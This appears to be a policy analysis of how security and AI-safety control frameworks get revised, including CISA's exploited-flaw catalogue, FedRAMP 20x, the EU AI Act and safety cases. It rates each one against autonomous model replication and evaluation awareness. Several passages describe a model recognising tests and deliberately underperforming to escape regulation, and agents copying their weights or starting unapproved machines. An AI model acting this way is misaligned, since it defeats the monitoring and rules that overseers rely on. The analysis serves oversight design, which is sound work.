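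The older document, SP 800-61, will take longer to change. NIST published it in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025, according to Nelson's slides. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of 2 November, lists another update among the agency's areas for future work but gives no date.

The key practices are voluntary and are addressed to those who run agents, not to those whom agents attack. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do recommend giving affected outsiders a way to report incidents and coordinating with them afterwards. But a company in Hugging Face's position would still depend on the developer to notice the incident and get in touch.

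### The White House deadlines

Commitments by the largest developers may have more practical force. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. These commitments are also voluntary, but they now have deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

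On this schedule, the auditors could be in place a month before they have a common standard to audit against. The key practices are an obvious starting point for that standard, since they already exist and an auditor could fairly easily check items such as single-use infrastructure or a monitored gateway. "Significant" actions and "clearly" stated scope would need firmer definitions first. The six companies also do not include everyone who runs powerful models with their safeguards switched off. They do not include Irregular, which built the environments in Anthropic's four incidents, or UK AISI, which ran its own test.

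## Update mechanisms compared

Whoever writes the minimum standards due in January 2027 will also have to decide how to change them later. Publishers can revise a list more often, tie revision to an event, or stop listing safeguards and ask for a result or an argument. Five criteria help to compare these approaches:

- Speed means a short revision lag, including the time organisations take to adopt a change.
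- Reach is the protection an approach gives against threats that nobody has listed yet.
- Auditability is how likely two competent assessors are to reach the same verdict on the same organisation.
- Cost is the work of complying, including the work of keeping up with changes.
- Resistance to quiet weakening is how hard it is for whoever controls the rules to loosen them without outsiders noticing or being able to object.

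Gains on one criterion often cost something on another, as with company safety frameworks, where speed comes at the expense of resistance to weakening.

### Revising the list faster

NIST can issue a patch release of SP 800-53 within weeks, though recent ones have added no mandatory requirements. Its AI overlays have progressed much more slowly, and the dated editions of its attack taxonomy impose no requirements. In each case, NIST staff decide when a change is due.

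HITRUST, a US company that certifies organisations against its own control catalogue, the HITRUST CSF, instead reviews threats on a regular schedule. It analyses breach data, threat intelligence and known attack techniques, and uses the results to decide which requirements belong in its assessments. One review covered the second half of 2025, but the company has since published quarterly reviews, including one for April to June 2026.

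HITRUST's *AI security threats aren’t waiting for security frameworks to catch up* reports that the company's work in the first quarter of 2026 covered 259 breaches, 4,761 articles and 399,764 indicators of attack techniques. It also reports that HITRUST's AI security certification covered more than 97 per cent of the adversarial AI techniques observed in that quarter. HITRUST sells the certification, and the percentage is based only on techniques observed in use. Capabilities that only researchers have demonstrated would not count, so HITRUST could reach 100 per cent without addressing autonomous replication or evaluation awareness.

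The reviews lead to changes. *HITRUST® January Quarterly 2026 Newsletter* (Del Giudice, Hamilton and Fonseca, 2026) reports that version 11.7 altered the requirements for e1 and i1, the company's two lighter assessments. After an earlier review, HITRUST removed a requirement from e1 for the first time, because it matched no technique observed in the period. Few publishers remove controls on the basis of evidence, as the long persistence of forced password changes shows. But six months of data can't show whether attackers have abandoned a technique for good or stopped using it because so many organisations block it. In the second case, removing the control would encourage them to resume.

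Certified organisations also change more slowly than the list because they may not have to meet a new requirement until their next assessment. An e1 or i1 certificate lasts one year, and r2, the most thorough, lasts two. If requirements change at random times, the average wait is six months for e1 and i1 and up to a year for r2.

### CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has gone furthest in separating a duty from the list it refers to. Its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue contains software flaws, not controls. Federal civilian agencies have a standing duty to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, so CISA can change what they must do any day by adding a flaw to the list, without rewriting a control. It added about 17 flaws a month in 2023.

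CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry:

- The flaw has an identifier in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has run malicious code against it on a system without the owner's permission.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor or removing the product.

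Failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders, count as evidence, but scanning, security research and published proof-of-concept code do not. The catalogue is therefore reactive by design, as *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) points out, and it can miss targeted attacks that never become public.

It is hard to measure how far the list lags behind the attacks. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to reconstruct the timelines from public records and found that most recorded exploitation dates are really the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw. In their first attempt, 40 per cent of the exploitation dates were wrong because one data collector had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack.

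Until 2026, agencies typically had two or three weeks to fix a newly listed flaw. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which combines and updates the directives of 2019 and 2021. One reason CISA gave was that AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The deadline now depends on the answers to four yes-or-no questions. The table rearranges the decision table in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

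| Exposed to the internet | Attack can be automated | Control the attacker gains | Deadline if listed | Deadline if not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
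| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days |

Listing shortens the deadline in seven of the eight rows. In the last row, agencies have three days even if nobody has yet exploited the flaw, and listing adds only a check for intruders. This matters for autonomous replication because a self-copying system would look for exposed flaws that are easy to exploit automatically and give total control. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could exploit newly published flaws using their public advisories, and a list that includes flaws only after evidence of attacks would not have protected its first victims in time.

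Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether they can. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that, at one large agency CISA analysed, 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day class and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch.

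### What studies found about patching speed

The older deadlines have a longer record. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw listed in the catalogue and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. It used the security company Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations, which could detect about a fifth of the listed flaws.

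Part of that difference comes from severity, since nearly 60 per cent of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Among critical flaws, organisations still fixed listed ones 2.6 times as fast, but among medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference. Listed flaws also get more press coverage and vendor warnings, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra speed is due to CISA's list.

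A better comparison is between federal agencies, which the deadlines bind, and other organisations. Agencies fixed 63 per cent more of the listed flaws on time, or about 15 percentage points more on average. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6 per cent on time and other organisations fixed 34.2 per cent. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a binding deadline helps. Even so, agencies left almost half of these critical flaws open past the deadline. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise them for missing a deadline.

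According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, Verizon found that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of their listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. These times are not comparable with Edwards's because the two studies used different data and methods.

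Over the same year, the median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16. Multiplying each median by the share of flaws fixed that year gives about four in both years (11 × 0.38 and 16 × 0.26). This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it is consistent with organisations having a roughly constant capacity for patching. If so, a longer list mostly adds to the backlog, and CISA's decision to let agencies postpone low-risk fixes may matter as much as the shorter deadlines.

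CISA's method works because a software flaw has an identifier, a victim and usually a patch. It could cover the flaws a model would exploit to copy itself, but not the ability to self-copy, which has no identifier, victim or patch. Evaluation awareness does not belong in such a catalogue at all, because no vendor can issue an update that stops a customer's model from recognising tests.

### Tying revision to an event

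An incident can prompt a publisher to act within months, as it did with the control on forged login tokens and the October 2026 key practices. Incidents are persuasive because they show that the threat is real, but they prompt action only after someone has been harmed. Capability thresholds in company frameworks are meant to prompt action earlier, but Anthropic's experience with automated research shows that a company can take a long time to decide whether it has crossed one.

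Legislators can also put a review date in the law, so that revision does not depend on an incident or a measurement. California did this in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. According to National Law Review, the law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These thresholds could go out of date quickly. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithmic efficiency triples. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a developer could then build it without coming under the law.

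*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires California's Department of Technology to assess recent developments every year and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the mechanism has no track record yet.

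The department can only recommend updates. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The Legislature must now adopt any update, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. If a development came at a random time, the next report would therefore follow six months later on average, and a new law would take effect at least a year after that. The total delay would average 18 months if the Legislature acted on the report at once.

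Changing the definitions requires a public vote, which is slow but makes them hard to loosen quietly. By contrast, SB 53 lets a large developer change its own framework at any time, but the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Developers can still weaken their frameworks, though critics can examine the change and the stated reason for it.

The annual review covers who falls under the law, not which safeguards they need. If researchers demonstrated a new form of replication in 2027, the Department of Technology could recommend a lower compute threshold, but it would not have to propose a control as part of the review.

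### Delegated acts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more power to make changes itself through delegated acts, which amend specified parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the power, which lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it.

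The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must use its power to amend this threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes that necessary. Its July 2025 guidelines still used the original number. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model individually, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, so the rules can cover a capable model below the threshold without an amendment.

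The Commission can also amend the list of high-risk uses of AI, which it must review every year. It may add a use only within the areas the Act already names, such as education or law enforcement, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of existing entries. To remove a use, it must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission also reviews the list of prohibited practices every year, but changing that list requires new legislation.

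These conditions protect against quiet weakening better than anything in the company frameworks. The power to adopt delegated acts is less useful for responding to a new capability, because most of the detailed safeguards for the largest models are in the Code of Practice. A delegated act could extend the duty to manage loss of control to more models without specifying how developers should prevent replication.

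Evaluation awareness gives lawmakers a reason to keep compute thresholds, though they are crude. If the Commission replaced its compute threshold with a capability benchmark, a model that recognised the benchmark and deliberately did badly might fall outside the rules. The model couldn't change how much compute had been used to train it. Applying the rules to any model that meets either threshold would cover efficient models that perform well on tests and heavily trained models that hide their capabilities, but it would still miss efficient models that deliberately underperform.

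### Stating the result

A publisher can also leave the list mostly unchanged and let organisations meet its goals by other means. PCI DSS, the payment card standard, has allowed this since version 4.0 through its "customised approach". Most requirements now come with an objective. For example, under one requirement a business must lock an account for at least 30 minutes after no more than ten failed logins. The objective is that attackers cannot get in by guessing login details online. A business with a better method may use it instead if it shows that the method meets the objective.

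The business has to document its control, analyse the risk, test the control and monitor it. The assessor then designs a test for that control. Assessors may not assess a control they helped to design. Businesses that assess themselves by questionnaire cannot use the approach. A few requirements, such as the ban on storing certain card data after a payment is authorised, allow no alternative.

A control objective deals with new attack methods better than a fixed instruction does, because the objective stays the same when the methods change. It doesn't help with harms for which nobody has written an objective. There is little public evidence on how many businesses use this approach or whether their controls work better than the standard ones. The extra paperwork probably limits it to large companies with unusual systems.

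For AI, one such objective could be the constraint from the hazard analysis that no copy of a model may run on a computer its developer does not control. The developer would choose how to enforce it, and an assessor could test the controls by trying to get a dummy file out of the network. An objective for evaluation awareness, such as "The model behaves the same in tests and in use", is easy to write but would be much harder to assess than the first, because an assessor who relies on tests cannot verify it.

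### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP, the US cloud authorisation programme, has rebuilt its process around results. FedRAMP (2025) said it was "operating in crisis" at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, when final authorisations took more than a year and sometimes almost two. In March 2025 it announced a replacement called 20x, which relies on key security indicators. These are short statements of a result, such as that all users log in by a method that is hard to intercept or impersonate. The provider writes software that repeatedly checks the result and reports it in machine-readable form.

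The indicators have not replaced the catalogue entirely. In the version for the first pilot, FedRAMP (2025) mapped each indicator to underlying controls in SP 800-53. The evidence required has changed more. FedRAMP describes the older certification as a point-in-time assessment based mainly on paperwork, while a 20x provider must show that it can check its security persistently.

| Stage | Dates | Result |
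|---|---|---|
| First pilot | April to September 2025 | 26 complete submissions, 13 reviewed by the end |
| Second pilot | November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 qualifying submissions, first authorisations on 6 March |
| Consolidated rules | 24 June 2026 | 20x opens beyond the pilots |
| First full Class C certification | Announced 2 November 2026 | 19 months after the launch of 20x |

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* dates the first authorisations to late July 2025, two months after submissions opened. The old process took one or two years, but the comparison is poor because these authorisations covered low-risk services from volunteers. FedRAMP revised the indicators between the pilots after feedback from participants (FedRAMP, 2025), and gave those who had passed the first pilot up to 12 months to adopt the new standards. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) then announced that 20x was no longer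 just a pilot.

The evidence so far is about how the process runs. FedRAMP believes the indicators improve security and has published lessons from its pilots, but it has not published a comparison of breaches among providers on the old and new paths. Such a comparison may take years because few providers have a full 20x certification and serious breaches are rare.

Continuous checks would help against some kinds of replication. If software compares the machines running on a provider's account with an approved inventory every hour, it can detect an extra machine within an hour of an agent starting it, assuming the agent cannot change the inventory or the check. A yearly audit would probably miss a machine that ran for a week.

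### Safety cases

A safety case goes further than a stated result because the developer has to explain why its system is safe. The developer starts with a main claim, for example that an agent cannot copy its weights out of the company unnoticed, then divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A reviewer looks for weak steps. A threat can defeat the argument even if no catalogue lists it, so a good reviewer has a reason to think of unlisted threats.

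Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Safety cases have failed seriously in other fields. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer that wants to release a model has a similar incentive to write a safety case that concludes the model is safe.

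Safety cases for frontier AI are at an early stage. Anthropic's arguments about risk resemble them, and OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines treat a full safety case as an aspiration. There is no evidence yet that developers who write safety cases have fewer incidents.

A safety case can also go out of date. If it rests on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 98 per cent chance of remaining true for a year, the chance that all of them do is about 67 per cent (0.98²⁰). Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases in 2015 to address this, and other researchers have since adapted the idea to frontier AI. The developer monitors each important assumption, and the case reopens when monitoring shows that one has failed.

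For example, a developer might argue that staff would notice an agent copying its weights because a limit on outgoing traffic makes the transfer take more than a day. This argument assumes that the limit is in force. A monitoring program measures the traffic every minute, and any reading above the limit suspends the agent until someone fixes the limit or revises the argument.

False alarms are a drawback of monitoring. If each of 20 monitors gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of months, the developer would have to reopen a sound case in about one month in three. It would soon be tempted to make the monitors less sensitive, so someone outside the team that wants to release the model should approve changes to the monitors.

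A dynamic case could use deployment data to check an assumption about evaluation awareness. Suppose tests support the claim that an agent breaks a rule in at most 1 per cent of tasks, but monitoring finds violations in 2 per cent of the first 10,000 real tasks. That finding would reopen the case even if nobody knew whether the model had recognised the tests. However, the correction would come only after release, and dynamic cases are still mostly a proposal for frontier AI.

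### Adoption, auditing and loosening

The most common objection to faster revision is that organisations can't keep up. Verizon's patching figures support this objection, and FedRAMP ran into a more basic problem in 2025, when it sent cloud providers urgent notices about a CISA emergency directive. The messages systematically failed to arrive because providers did not maintain their inboxes and ticketing systems (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP responded with a rule about answering its messages, which took effect in January 2026 with a grace period until July, and it now tests the inboxes. A publisher planning monthly changes should probably check first that organisations receive its notices.

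Rules issued quickly also contain more mistakes. According to its change log, FedRAMP updated its consolidated rules the day after releasing them, and again in July and September, to fix errors and clarify wording. Small corrections are better than leaving errors in place for years, but readers have to spend time on each one.

Publishers can reduce this burden by changing a small part of the rules often and the rest rarely. CISA adds flaws to its list continually but went more than four years between directives. A publisher of AI controls could similarly keep a stable control that requires tests for dangerous capabilities and update a separate list of the capabilities to test for. Organisations would then have to change their tests but not their whole compliance programme.

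Flexible wording raises the opposite worry, that nobody can audit it. FedRAMP concluded from its first pilot that the traditional control-by-control audit would have to change entirely. After the second, FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors valued working closely with providers but were unsure how deeply and widely to test. It also found that reviews went faster when a provider clearly defined what would count as a failed check. This helps with some vague requirements, because a provider can choose its own means and still state in advance what result would show that they don't work. It helps less where experts disagree about what failure would look like, as they do with evaluation awareness.

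The people who revise a list may also loosen it, and faster revision makes that easier, though not all loosening is bad. CISA's 2019 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix a high-severity flaw on a system exposed to the internet. The new directive gives them 60 days if the flaw is unlisted, is hard to exploit automatically and gives an attacker only partial control. CISA published the change and explained that it wanted agencies to spend their time on more dangerous flaws, so outsiders can dispute the choice.

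A publisher could also make controls slower to loosen than to tighten. It might put a stricter control into force at once and take comments afterwards, but require a comment period and outside approval before removing one. The AI Act's conditions for removing a use from the high-risk list work partly this way. The drawback is that lists would tend to grow, as they already do, so the publisher would need to review old entries on a fixed schedule to keep the backlog down.

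### Ratings

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and in the revision records. A high rating is good in every column except cost, where a low rating is good for those who comply.

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | Speed | Reach | Auditability | Cost | Resistance to quiet weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 patch releases | In use | Medium: quick to issue, optional to adopt | Low | High | Low | High |
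| AI overlays and dated editions | Overlays unfinished, editions in use | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| HITRUST threat reviews | In use | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| CISA's catalogue | In use, new deadlines from 7 December | High | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Guidance after incidents | In use, voluntary | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Company capability thresholds | In use | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
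| SB 53 yearly review | First report due 1 January 2027 | Low | Low | High | Low | High |
| AI Act delegated acts | Power in force | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| PCI DSS customised approach | In use | High within an objective | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| FedRAMP 20x | In use, few full certifications | High | Medium | Medium | High at first | Medium |
| Safety cases | Established elsewhere, early for AI | Medium | High | Low | High | Low |
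| Dynamic safety cases | Mostly proposed for AI | High if the monitors work | High | Low | High | Medium |

Applied to the two test capabilities, the mechanisms differ more in what they can change than in how fast they change it.

| Mechanism | Autonomous replication | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 patch releases | Could add a control, but would not bind most cloud providers | Could change assessment procedures as well as controls |
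| AI overlays and dated editions | Could select existing controls on weights and agents | Could explain how to interpret test results |
| HITRUST threat reviews | Would respond after attackers used it | Unlikely to register it, since it is not an attack |
| CISA's catalogue | Speeds up fixes for the flaws a copy would exploit | No effect |
| Guidance after incidents | The October 2026 practices cover channels for copying weights | The October 2026 practices have no heading for it |
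| Company capability thresholds | Demoted or dropped by three developers | Can make the threshold tests themselves unreliable |
| SB 53 yearly review | Changes which developers the law covers, not their safeguards | Compute thresholds are unaffected by it |
| AI Act delegated acts | Can bring more models under existing duties | Could distort any capability benchmark the Commission adds |
| PCI DSS customised approach | A similar objective could ban copies outside the developer's control | An objective is easy to write and hard to verify |
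| FedRAMP 20x | Frequent checks could expose unapproved machines | Checks of settings still work, checks of behaviour may not |
| Safety cases | Can cover routes that no list names | Reviewers can challenge evidence from tests |
| Dynamic safety cases | Monitors can check limits on traffic and permissions | Deployment data can contradict test results, after release |
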